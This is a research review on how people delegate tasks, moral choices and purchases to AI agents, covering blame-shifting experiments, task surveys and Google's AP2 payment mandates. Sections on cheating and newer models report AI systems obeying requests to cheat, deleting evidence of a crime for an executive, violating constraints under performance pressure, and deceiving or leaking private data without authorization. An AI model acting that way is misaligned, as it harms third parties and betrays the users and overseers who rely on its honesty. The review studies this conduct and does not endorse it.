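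These experiments may understate how much people want to decide for themselves in work they care about. A participant who kept the choice of shapes was making a financial mistake, because she knew nothing about the shapes that the algorithm didn't. Ruth, however, knows things about her trip that her assistant doesn't. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may have come to value choice because their own choices usually suit them better and because they learn from choosing. Neither benefit existed in the shapes task, but both often exist in ordinary life, so a habit that looks irrational in the laboratory may be fairly sensible outside it. Some open-ended tasks also have no agreed right answer for an experiment to reward, which is a particular problem with moral choices like those in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026).

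People's first decision about whether to delegate is also a poor guide to their later ones. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments in which people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more money, and less likely if playing for themselves had. Principals in the 50-round card game delegated more as they gained experience, while people in the pricing game delegated less. Someone who refuses to let an agent touch her calendar may let it manage the whole calendar a few months later, or the reverse, depending on what it did in between.

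How participants are paid also matters. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, published up to 2023, and roughly four in ten mentioned a flat payment but no bonus. A flat payment gives participants no financial reason to care whether the AI is right. A bonus does, but Kaur and colleagues point out that money can then replace the imagined stakes as the main motive. For example, a participant playing a doctor may think about the bonus instead of the patient.

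The students who used OpenClaw received a flat $20, so a bad email to the professor did not reduce their pay. But Pochampally and colleagues gave them ordinary tasks without stating the agent's accuracy, and the students watched the agent act. Their complaint about the missing preview could hardly have come up in the bicycle experiment, where forecasts were not sent to anyone and participants had already agreed to the model's numbers.

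Experiments with a stated accuracy are therefore better at predicting the direction of some effects than their size. People will probably keep some decisions that an agent would make better, and delegate more if they can adjust the result. But researchers can't calculate from a £3 control premium on a choice between shapes how many emails someone will insist on approving. To test whether control premiums are related to how people use agents, they could measure people's premiums in the laboratory and then give the same people an agent for a month. If those with high premiums approved no more of its actions by hand than everyone else, the premium would be a poor guide to how people use agents.

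## Delegating moral choices and responsibility

People often give up money to keep a decision, but there are others they would gladly hand off. Suppose Ruth has to choose which of two junior colleagues gets her firm's only travel grant. She could have her AI assistant read the applications and award the grant. She might do this because she thinks it would choose better than she would, because she dreads disappointing either colleague, or because one of them is her friend's son and she wants him to win without seeming to have picked him.

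Each motive would lead to different behaviour. If Ruth wants a better decision, she will lose interest in delegating once she learns that the assistant chooses no better than a coin toss. If she only wants relief, tossing a coin will work just as well. If she wants cover, she will delegate only if she expects the assistant to pick her friend's son, and she will care a lot about who might blame her.

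### Shifting blame to a person

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people delegate because they want to avoid blame, using groups of four students in Zurich. Player A could either give everyone five points or give nine each to A and B and one each to two receivers. A could also delegate the choice to B, who earned the same as A under either option. Afterwards, one receiver could give up a point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

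When player A chose the unfair split directly, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and player B chose the unfair split, they took only 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. 17% of A players delegated when receivers couldn't punish anyone, and 56% did when receivers could, which is good evidence that people delegate to avoid punishment. But being able to delegate didn't make unfairness more common. When receivers could punish, the unfair split came about in 38% of groups where A couldn't delegate and 39% of groups where A could, so the option mostly changed who was punished.

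An AI agent has no points to lose, so it is more like the die that player A could delegate to in another version of Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. The die produced the unfair split 40% of the time. Receivers took 4.64 points from an A who chose that split directly and 2.98 from an A whose die produced it. Delegating to a die cut A's punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person cut it by more than two-thirds.

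Delegating a decision to an AI agent might shift more blame away from the delegator than rolling a die would, if people think of the agent as choosing. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that receivers punished intermediaries for choosing an unfair split even though both options were unfair. Receivers didn't impose this extra punishment on intermediaries who only triggered a random draw.

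If Ruth instead makes the decision herself and has the assistant announce it, that could backfire. In an experiment by Garofalo and Rott (*Shifting blame?*), receivers punished unfair decisions more heavily when a human spokesperson announced them, and part of the extra punishment fell on the decision maker.

### A choice between two charities

Hüholt and Szech designed a moral choice that gave nobody a selfish reason to delegate. Their two experiments had 5,639 participants, who could choose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net that would protect one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice didn't affect participants' pay, and nobody could punish them for it. If a participant did nothing for 20 seconds, the money went to the net. The researchers carried out the choices of about one participant in ten.

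Each participant could make the choice or delegate it, some to an AI and others to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. The second used representative samples from Germany and the United States, and half of its participants were told that the donation was only hypothetical.

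| Who saw the offer | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real donations | 17% | 6.75% |
| Second experiment, everyone | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second experiment, real donations | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donations | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most participants in every group kept the decision, including about 70% of those in the group that delegated most, so the results don't show that people want AI to make their moral choices. However, a larger minority delegated when the delegate was an AI than when it was a stranger. Real consequences widened this gap by raising delegation to the AI and lowering delegation to the stranger.

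Participants may have delegated less often to a person than to the AI because they didn't want to burden a stranger with a hard choice. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 Americans, telling some of them that the stranger had already decided and wouldn't have to do anything more. About 11% delegated to a person whether or not they were told this, compared with 18.6% who delegated to the AI.

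In the first experiment, 68 people delegated to the AI and 27 delegated to a person. Similar numbers in each group wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility (13 who chose the AI and 12 who chose a person). Most of the difference came from people who expected a better decision, a reason given by 30 of those who chose the AI but only one of those who chose a person. A smaller part came from people who found the choice difficult or had no clear preference, who included 22 of those who chose the AI and 14 of those who chose a person.

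### Convenient beliefs about the AI

So many people expected a better decision from the AI even though the researchers had told them nothing about its abilities. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated the kind of person the other group could have delegated to.

Hüholt and Szech suspect that some participants thought well of the AI because this gave them a respectable reason to avoid the choice. To test this, they asked everyone in the second experiment, including those who couldn't delegate to an AI, how well an AI could make such decisions. The researchers had assigned participants to groups at random, so prior opinions of AI should have been about the same in every group. Participants who could delegate to a person gave the AI an average rating of 2.47 out of 5, whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Those who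 could delegate to an AI gave it 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real, which was when they had the most to gain from believing in the AI.

That pattern is consistent with self-serving belief, but it also has an innocent explanation. Participants who learned that a university would let an AI direct real money to sick children may reasonably have inferred that the AI was fairly good at it. Participants with a hypothetical donation, or with only a person to delegate to, had no such evidence.

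In another set of ratings, participants who could delegate a real donation to an AI rated AI higher on its capacity for feelings such as compassion and guilt, but not on its capacity for planning and foresight. This counts somewhat against the innocent explanation, because someone who inferred competence from the university's trust would more naturally have raised the rating for planning and foresight. Still, all of these shifts are small, and even the highest average, 2.81, is below the middle of the scale. Self-serving belief probably explains some of the delegation to AI, but few participants can have come to think highly of it.

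People also seem to have delegated partly for relief. In the second experiment, 41% of those who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. People who delegated also felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. But this is only a correlation, and people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

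### Asking a machine to cheat

The charity experiments left out selfishness, the main subject of *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes 13 experiments, most of which used a simple test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported each one, and earned one cent per point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

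In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Some gave the program a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from: honest, somewhat dishonest, or all sixes. The rest set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

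| How participants reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the program | about 50% |
| Set a goal for the program | about 15% |

The results were similar in a second experiment that made delegation optional, and about half of the participants delegated with each method. Köbis and colleagues argue that cheating feels worse when people have to spell it out. Cheating is hard to deny after writing "if the die shows 2, report 6", but easier to deny after turning a dial towards profit and leaving the details to the machine.

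The 15% figure exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest. Somebody who stopped one setting short of full accuracy had not clearly decided to cheat, and people who turned the dial at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. Participants weren't choosing at random, since many chose the maximum-profit setting, and the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the false reports instead.

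The third study is the most relevant to today's agents, because people usually instruct them in ordinary language. Its 390 participants wrote instructions for both a person and a language model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with written rules, and there was no clear evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more. In a similar study about declaring income for tax, participants asked the machine for slightly more cheating. On average, they wanted the machine to declare 83% of their income and the person 85%.

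Human and AI delegates differed much more in how often they carried out requests to cheat than in the requests they received. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, while people carried out 42%, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. In the tax task, the figures were 61% for GPT-4 and 26% for people. Replacing human delegates with GPT-4 can therefore more than double cheating, even if people request it no more often.

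Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating. The most effective message forbade false reports of die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions. But a user who wants to cheat won't add such a message, so the company running the agent would have to write one for each kind of task and attach it to every request.

The experiments also give some reason for optimism. Köbis and colleagues found that after trying both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants in the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves next time, including a majority of those who had cheated.

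### Newer models and worse requests

The language models in these experiments (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old. Later tests have found large differences between models. For *I must delete the evidence* (2026), Rivasseau put 16 models in charge of monitoring messages at an invented bank. The chief executive had apparently injured an employee who had found evidence of fraud, and asked the model to delete the employee's messages. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, ten per model. GPT-5.2, o3 and both Claude models never deleted anything, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Gemini 3 Pro deleted the messages in nine runs and GPT-4.1 in all ten.

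One of those Claude models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat on die rolls. A model's willingness to help someone lie for a few cents is therefore a poor guide to what it will do about a violent crime, and the reverse is probably also true. Rivasseau's test used one scenario with one wording, so it can't show where between those extremes a model starts to refuse.

Forging a document is closer to what an ordinary user might ask for. *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries?* (2026) tested 15 models with requests to edit a pay stub. Fable, Opus and Muse Spark never made an edit, while GPT-6 Astra's refusals depended on the wording. Some of this variation may be reasonable, since a payroll clerk correcting an error and a tenant inflating her income might ask for the same edit.

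*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models by either ordering them directly to reach a target or only pressuring them to perform well. Most models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at least 25% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% to 62.8%.

Users may benefit from an agent's misconduct without asking for it. In *Trilemma* (2026), nine models acted as personal agents for colleagues who shared a task. All nine deceived others, revealed private information or made commitments that their users hadn't authorized, without being told to. The outcome usually matched what the user wanted, so the user had little reason to check how the agent had achieved it. If Ruth's assistant gets her out of a panel she is dreading by telling the organiser that she is ill, she benefits from a lie she neither told nor requested, and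 she may be tempted not to read the log.

Only repeating the die-roll experiment with current models would show whether the gap between human and machine delegates has closed. The finding that people ask for more cheating when they can be vague is likely to hold up longer than the finding that machines nearly always comply.

### Does the machine take the blame?

Delegation protects a person from blame only if other people accept it as an excuse. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports an experiment in which 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles, with another participant's pay depending on the result. Each could submit their own answers or delegate to a person or an algorithm, which the researchers had set to perform as well as the people in the room. The affected participants then said how much they would add to or take from the other person's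 pay in each case, up to 40 units (€4).

In the group that could delegate to an algorithm, people who did the work themselves got an average bonus of 8.53 units after a failure, while those who delegated got 12.96. In the group that could delegate to another person, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26, a difference that could be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

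That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. Delegating to the algorithm earned an extra 4.4 units and delegating to a person earned an extra 1.0. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives the gap between them a standard error of about 2.7 units, so it could easily be chance. Participants also didn't take much advantage of the leniency, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a person, and that difference isn't significant either.

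More recent studies suggest the opposite. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) described a bank employee who processes loans with a partner, and a harmful mistake that neither had clearly caused. People held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they imagined being the employee. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as having less freedom to act than a human colleague.

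The two results are compatible if blame depends on how much of the decision the person kept. The bank employee was still working on the loans, while participants who delegated the puzzles had no further part in them. Two other studies fit this explanation. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that when the human and the AI both had moderate freedom to act, participants put more blame on whichever carried out a hack. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people who oversaw an AI felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. If Ruth sets the criteria for the travel grant and approves the assistant's pick, her colleagues will probably blame her for the choice.

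Some evidence also suggests that avoiding blame isn't the main reason people delegate to AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants played games for real stakes and could let a language model decide for them. They could shift blame to the AI only if other players knew it had made the choice, but they delegated slightly more when this was hidden, 55% against 51% in a game about trust. Some may have delegated to save effort, because participants had to write a justification only if they decided for themselves.

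### Why surveys find more opposition

Surveys usually find that people don't want machines to make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray (2018), a well-known example that Hüholt and Szech discuss, found opposition to this in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the machine's decision turned out well. People's answers might differ from their behaviour in the charity experiments because the donations were real, the alternative to the AI was different, or participants had to make the decision themselves.

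When the donation was hypothetical, as in a survey, people still delegated more often to the AI than to a person, by about 5 percentage points. A real donation widened the gap to about 14 points, so real consequences can explain only part of the preference.

The alternative to the AI matters more. People answering a survey about medicine are likely to compare a machine with a doctor, who has training and a duty to the patient. In the charity experiments, the alternative was a random stranger with neither. Most participants also chose to make the decision themselves, which is consistent with the surveys, so the two sets of results conflict much less than they appear to.

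The charity experiments can't test the effect of a person's role, because they included only people making the decision, not people affected by it, such as the children's parents. Hüholt and Szech cite Freisinger and Schneider's (2024) study of a hypothetical layoff, in which people deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to an AI than people deciding for someone else, while those whom the decision would affect generally preferred a human. This suggests that role matters even when nothing real is at stake. In interviews, the main reason people gave for delegating was to escape the burden of responsibility. Ruth may be relieved to let the assistant award the travel grant, but the colleague who doesn't get it will probably wish Ruth had read the applications.

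## Which tasks people say they would hand over

Ruth might let her AI assistant book a dental check-up but insist on writing her own letter to a friend whose father has died. Her willingness to delegate a task is how much of it she would let an agent do if she could choose. A task's delegability is how willing people in general are to delegate it. Researchers mostly measure both with surveys that describe a task and ask people how much of it they would give to an AI.

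Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed that whether people would hand a task to AI depends on four factors. Motivation is how much a person enjoys the task, values it or wants to master it. Difficulty is how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes, and how confident the person is that they can do it. Risk is how likely the task is to fail, how much harm a failure would do, and whether someone would be held accountable for it. Trust is whether the person thinks the AI can do the task and will protect their interests, and how much they need it to explain itself.

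In one survey, Americans gave 992 usable responses about 100 tasks. Each respondent rated a single task, with some imagining doing it themselves and others imagining asking someone else to do it. They chose one of four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with an AI's help, an AI leading with a person's help, or the AI alone. The most popular choice was a person leading with an AI's help, which is closer to taking advice than to delegating. No task had an average rating close to full automation.

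Among people who imagined doing the task themselves, the amount they would delegate correlated most strongly with their belief that the AI could do it (0.52) and would protect their interests (0.48). They would delegate less of a task that required social skill (−0.30) or creativity (−0.22). Neither motivation nor risk correlated significantly with delegation after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran.

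Motivation seems to explain the difference between one pair of tasks. Respondents trusted an AI about equally to read their child a bedtime story and to schedule an important business meeting, and they considered the scheduling riskier. Yet they would hand over much more of the scheduling (3.0 on the four-point scale, against 1.8 for the story), apparently because they would enjoy reading the story themselves. Only about five people rated each task, so this is more an illustration than a finding. Because nobody rated two tasks, the survey also can't show whether the same person keeps the tasks she likes and hands over the rest.

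### Forty-five tasks in nine areas of life

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered nine areas of life, with five scenarios for each. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area and rated how much of the work they would want to give an AI that could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). Respondents also said what they would pay for an automated version.

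| Area | Two of its five tasks | Average amount for the AI to do (0–4) | Median one-off payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels; making a packing list | 2.40 | $5 |
| Communication | Drafting messages; scheduling appointments | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | Making flashcards; writing and debugging code | 2.26 | $10 |
| Household | Finding recipes; adjusting lighting and temperature | 2.09 | $10 |
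| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions; tracking a budget | 2.07 | $10 |
| Workplace | Organizing receipts; reviewing job applicants | 1.96 | $15 |
| Physical health | Tracking medication; planning workouts | 1.95 | $10 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles; editing video | 1.93 | $10 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 | $5 |

Mental health clearly ranks last, and 32% of the answers there were "none". The five areas from household to creative work are too close to rank, because their averages differ by at most 0.16 and each has a standard error of roughly 0.08, estimated from the overall spread of answers. An average can also hide disagreement, as in personal finance, where 19% of answers were "none" and 17% were "the entire amount".

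Communication scored high, but its scenario about messages covered only drafting them, and others covered translation and summaries, so most of the area involved no contact with anyone else. The score therefore doesn't show that people want agents to send their email, and it is compatible with the students' wish to see an email before OpenClaw sent it. Travel includes both buying a ticket and making a packing list. With fewer than 60 ratings per task, Wheeler and colleagues did not compare individual tasks, so the survey can't show whether people would hand over the packing list more readily than the ticket purchase.

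How willing people are to hand over a task also differs from how much they value the help. Respondents wanted an AI to do the most in travel but would pay very little for it. They would pay the most for help at work, where they wanted the AI to do less than average.

### What predicted the answers

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor related to the answers, holding the others constant. Answers were 0.47 points higher on the 0–4 scale for each extra point of trust in the agent, which was measured on a five-point scale. They were 0.20 points higher for each extra point of desire for the AI to lead, and 0.07 points higher for each extra point of expected savings. People who had already used AI for the task scored 0.16 points higher. Answers were 0.08 points lower for each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling.

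The figure for leadership explains little, because wanting an AI to lead a task is nearly the same as wanting it to do a lot of the task. The figure for trust is more informative than it looks. Respondents were asked to assume that the AI could do the whole task, so doubts about its ability should have mattered much less. They seem to have kept those doubts in mind anyway, or to have doubted that the agent would act in their interests.

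With the other factors held constant, concern about privacy made almost no difference (0.003 per point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.043), and the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large effect. This doesn't show that people ignore privacy when they decide what to delegate, because trust was one of the factors held constant. If someone trusts an agent less because it might share their bank records, their reluctance counts as an effect of trust, not of privacy. The analysis also compared tasks only within the same area, which removes the contrast between finance, where privacy worries were high, and learning, where they were low.

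### Doing the work and having the last word

Wheeler and colleagues separate four aspects of delegation: execution (how much of the work the AI does), collaboration (how involved the person stays), leadership (who directs the work) and authority (who approves, changes or overrules the important steps). They do so because a single score for how much a person would delegate can't show whether someone who wants an agent to do all the work also wants it to make the decisions.

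One scenario was scheduling an appointment with a provider, such as a dentist. Ruth could hand over all the execution by having the assistant contact the practice and find free times. They might collaborate through a short exchange about which mornings suit her. If the assistant noticed that she was overdue for a check-up and proposed one, it would also be leading. She could still keep the authority, like one respondent who wanted the agent to find and coordinate times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

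How much users collaborate with an agent and whether they keep final authority can vary separately. For example, a user might spend an hour discussing hotels with an assistant and then let it choose and book one. This user would be hard to place in the five user roles described by Feng and colleagues, because each role combines involvement with control.

The evidence that people want this particular arrangement is thinner. Wheeler and colleagues measured the first three aspects with rating scales, but authority emerged only from written answers about how the AI should do the task, a question not shown to people who wanted no AI at all. In about 48% of those answers, respondents asked the AI to carry out the task, and in 66% they asked for help or collaboration, with 26% including both requests. Only 9% explicitly reserved approval or a final say for the respondent. The researchers had not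 asked about approval, so the other respondents may have taken it for granted or may not have cared.

### What workers want and what experts think necessary

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers rated how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do the task completely. The average rating was above the middle of the five-point scale for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

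Workers also rated how much human collaboration with an AI each task would need, from none to essential, and 52 AI experts did the same. The workers' usual rating indicated more human involvement than the experts' on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on about a quarter.

Shao and colleagues interpret the 47.5% as a preference for human agency. However, the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much the worker wanted. A credit analyst who answers "considerable" may enjoy the work or may expect the AI to misread the accounts. The gap between workers' and experts' ratings could therefore come partly from a disagreement about what AI can do, since workers know more about the job and experts know more about the technology. The experts were judging the AI of early 2025, so their ratings are now out of date, and a new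 panel might well decide that even less human involvement is necessary.

The first question is a better guide to what workers want, because they answer it assuming the AI is capable. Their answers correlated weakly (0.17) with the experts' view of what AI could do. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint of the scale.

### Tasks people would keep from a perfect agent

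An agent that never made mistakes would remove Ruth's worry about flights booked for the wrong day, but she might still have reasons to do some things herself.

Enjoyment is the best documented of these reasons. Shao and colleagues found that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28). The researchers had asked workers to think about enjoyment and job security just before rating each task, which may have strengthened the link. In the survey of everyday tasks, extreme worry about lost fulfilment lowered the preferred amount of automation by only about 0.3 points compared with no worry. But that is an average over 45 tasks, including chores such as sorting receipts that few people find fulfilling. The effect could be much larger for the few tasks someone loves.

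Some people keep a task because they want to stay good at it. One of the 1,250 professionals Anthropic (2025) interviewed, a data quality manager, compared relying on AI to using a translation app, which conveys the words without teaching the user the language. It is unclear how much skill people lose. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed Claude users for its June *Economic Index* report, those who delegated most said they were learning as much as everyone else. The company acknowledges that these are self-assessments and don't rule out that people are losing skills.

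Authorship matters when people value something partly because they made it. A worker in the study by Shao and colleagues praised AI's efficiency and even its creativity, then added, "But I create my design by myself." People don't always act on this preference. All 125 creative professionals Anthropic interviewed wanted to stay in control of their output, but one artist described the split as "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

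When a task involves a relationship, the other person's wishes matter too. A salesperson told Anthropic that colleagues can tell when AI has written an email and feel slighted that the sender didn't bother. Ruth's friend would value her letter partly because she took the trouble to write it, so even a better-written letter from the assistant would lack something the friend values. Concern for relationships can also be a reason to delegate other tasks, as with a pastor who wanted AI to take over administrative work to have more time with people.

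None of these reasons weakens as models improve. Fear of losing their jobs also made workers less keen to automate, and that fear probably grows as models improve. But these reasons often apply to only part of a task. Someone may want to choose the restaurant for their anniversary but not want to wait on hold to book a table.

### Whether people do what they say

People do not have to act on their answers to hypothetical questions. When Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents what one-time price they would pay for an automated task, the median answer was $10, but one answer was $200,000. The respondents were also unusually keen on the technology, and 54% used language models at least daily, so the general public would probably hand over less.

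Surveys can rank tasks correctly even when the amounts are wrong. Suppose people say they would hand over 60% of their travel planning and 30% of their health tasks, but actually hand over 20% and 10%. Their answers overstate both by a factor of three, but the order is right, so a company could still use them to decide which agent to build first.

Rankings can change with experience. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers asked people before and after a month of daily AI use whom they would choose to talk to about personal matters. The share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, and it fell more among people assigned to discuss personal topics with the AI than among those assigned other topics. Mental health might rank closer to the other areas if more people tried using an agent for it.

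No published study seems to have compared the tasks people say they would give an agent with a record of the tasks the same people then gave it. In *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026), graduate students reported how much automation they wanted on twelve academic tasks and how much they used AI for them, and on most tasks they wanted more than they used. Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to logs of their sessions and found that people who used Claude in more automated ways thought AI could do more of their work, but it did not ask them what they would let AI do.

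In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 50 students an AI assistant for 16 tasks in a content management system, such as creating posts and deleting users. They recorded how the students used it but did not ask about their preferences. The students used the assistant about as often for deletions as for harmless look-ups, and roughly half of the variation in use came from differences between people. The system existed only for the experiment, so a wrong deletion had no consequences for them, and they might be more careful with their own files. A survey beforehand would have shown whether each student's answers predicted which tasks they delegated, or only how much they used the assistant overall.

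## Letting agents spend money and negotiate

Booking a flight spends Ruth's money, unlike making a packing list. Authority to buy has six parts, and an instruction like "Book me a flight to Denver for under $400" specifies only some of them.

| Part | Ruth's choice | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $400 at most, fees included | The assistant buys a $900 ticket |
| Merchant | Either of two airlines | It buys from a reseller that gives no refunds |
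| Item | One seat to Denver on 12 March | It buys the wrong day, or two seats |
| Time limit | Friday evening | It buys a ticket after Ruth has bought one herself |
| Payment credential | Her own card | It charges her employer's card |
| Right to commit | It may accept the terms and pay | It can only fill a basket and wait for her |

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this authority in signed digital documents called mandates. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the companies that handle the money check it.

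### Ruth approves the final basket

If Ruth is at her screen, the purchase follows the "human present" sequence in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The assistant finds a $380 flight and puts it in a basket with the airline.
2. The airline signs the basket, which fixes the flight, the price and the terms.
3. The assistant picks one of Ruth's cards from her credential provider, the company that holds her card details.
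4. It drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", an approval screen that must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
5. Ruth reads the screen and approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
6. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token, which stands in for her card number.
7. The airline compares the checkout mandate with its basket and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that basket.
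8. The airline and the processor send back signed receipts.

Both mandates contain a short code computed from the basket's contents. If anyone changes the date or the price after Ruth approves, the code no longer matches and the purchase fails. If the assistant misread "3/12" as 3 December, the approval screen gives her a last chance to notice.

### Ruth sets limits and leaves

Now suppose Ruth wants the assistant to wait for a fare below $400 while she is travelling. The assistant must first tell her how it has interpreted her request. She then approves a set of limits instead of a basket, and the trusted surface signs them as "open" mandates that only her assistant can use. When a suitable fare appears, the assistant signs the final, "closed" mandates itself and presents both sets. The credential provider checks the payment against her limits, and the airline checks the basket.

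AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a user can set on payments, including the amount, the payee, the card and the dates. The user can also set a separate total budget for repeated purchases. In the worked example, the user allows one payment of up to $200 within an hour, and the agent spends $199 on gold sneakers.

Sneakers are an easy case because the user knew exactly which pair she wanted. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on the basket: the merchant and a list of acceptable items, which the merchant matches by identification code. Neither limit can express "a direct flight, and no night in an airport", although developers can define others. An airline that is unsure whether a basket meets Ruth's wishes can ask her to approve it. This protects her, but it defeats the purpose of delegating the purchase if she is on a plane.

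These checks also can't catch a mistake that is already in the limits. The assistant drafts the mandates, so if it has misread the date, it will ask Ruth to approve flights on 3 December, and every later check will pass because the purchase matches what she signed. She has the same chance to notice the mistake as before, but it comes earlier, on a screen that may list several flights instead of one.

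Google only recently added payments without the user present to AP2, in version 0.2. It released that version when it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the donation to 28 April 2026. A FIDO working group is now developing AP2 further, together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card specifications, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' card payments. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. AP2 is therefore a good guide to what a record of authority can contain, but Ruth can't yet count on having that safeguard at every checkout.

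### Do people let agents buy?

Figures about AI shopping often combine three activities: searching for products, filling a basket and paying. Someone who uses an assistant to compare fares every week may never have given it their card details.

The evidence is strongest for product search. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) cites Morgan Stanley consumer surveys that found growing use of generative AI to research and find products. It also cites a Salesforce report in which 75% of retailers said AI agents would be essential by 2026, but that figure measures sellers' expectations, and Salesforce sells agents. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), FIDO's chief executive repeats a forecast of $3 trillion to $5 trillion in agent-led commerce by 2030, which doesn't measure anyone's behaviour.

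The best evidence on letting agents fill a shopping cart is the experiment in which people trusted an assistant less when it filled the cart with little explanation than when it recommended products. The evidence on letting agents pay is weaker still. The survey of everyday tasks asked people how much of a flight booking they would want an AI to do, but their answers don't show whether they would let it pay.

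Card records can't easily fill this gap. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorized an agent to do. The most useful statistic would be the share of agent-filled baskets that agents also paid for without the user seeing them first. A representative survey could measure this if it asked people about their last purchase instead of their general willingness to let agents pay.

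### How well agents choose products

Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop to test how agents choose. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025 and now well behind the best models. In most tests, their only instruction was to pick something good for a typical person.

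When given a budget, colour or brand, the agents almost never chose a product that didn't fit it. They were a little less reliable when the eight products differed only in price or rating. GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper item about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed a product rated 0.1 stars higher 28.7% of the time. These mistakes matter little to the user. If one $50 lamp is 1% cheaper than the rest, missing it 9% of the time costs less than five cents per purchase on average.

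Page layout mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose an item 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price, so a $20 mousepad in the bottom row would compete about equally with the same one at $40 in the top row. The doubling is probably an extrapolation, since the researchers kept their price changes modest. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row offset only a 17% price increase. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

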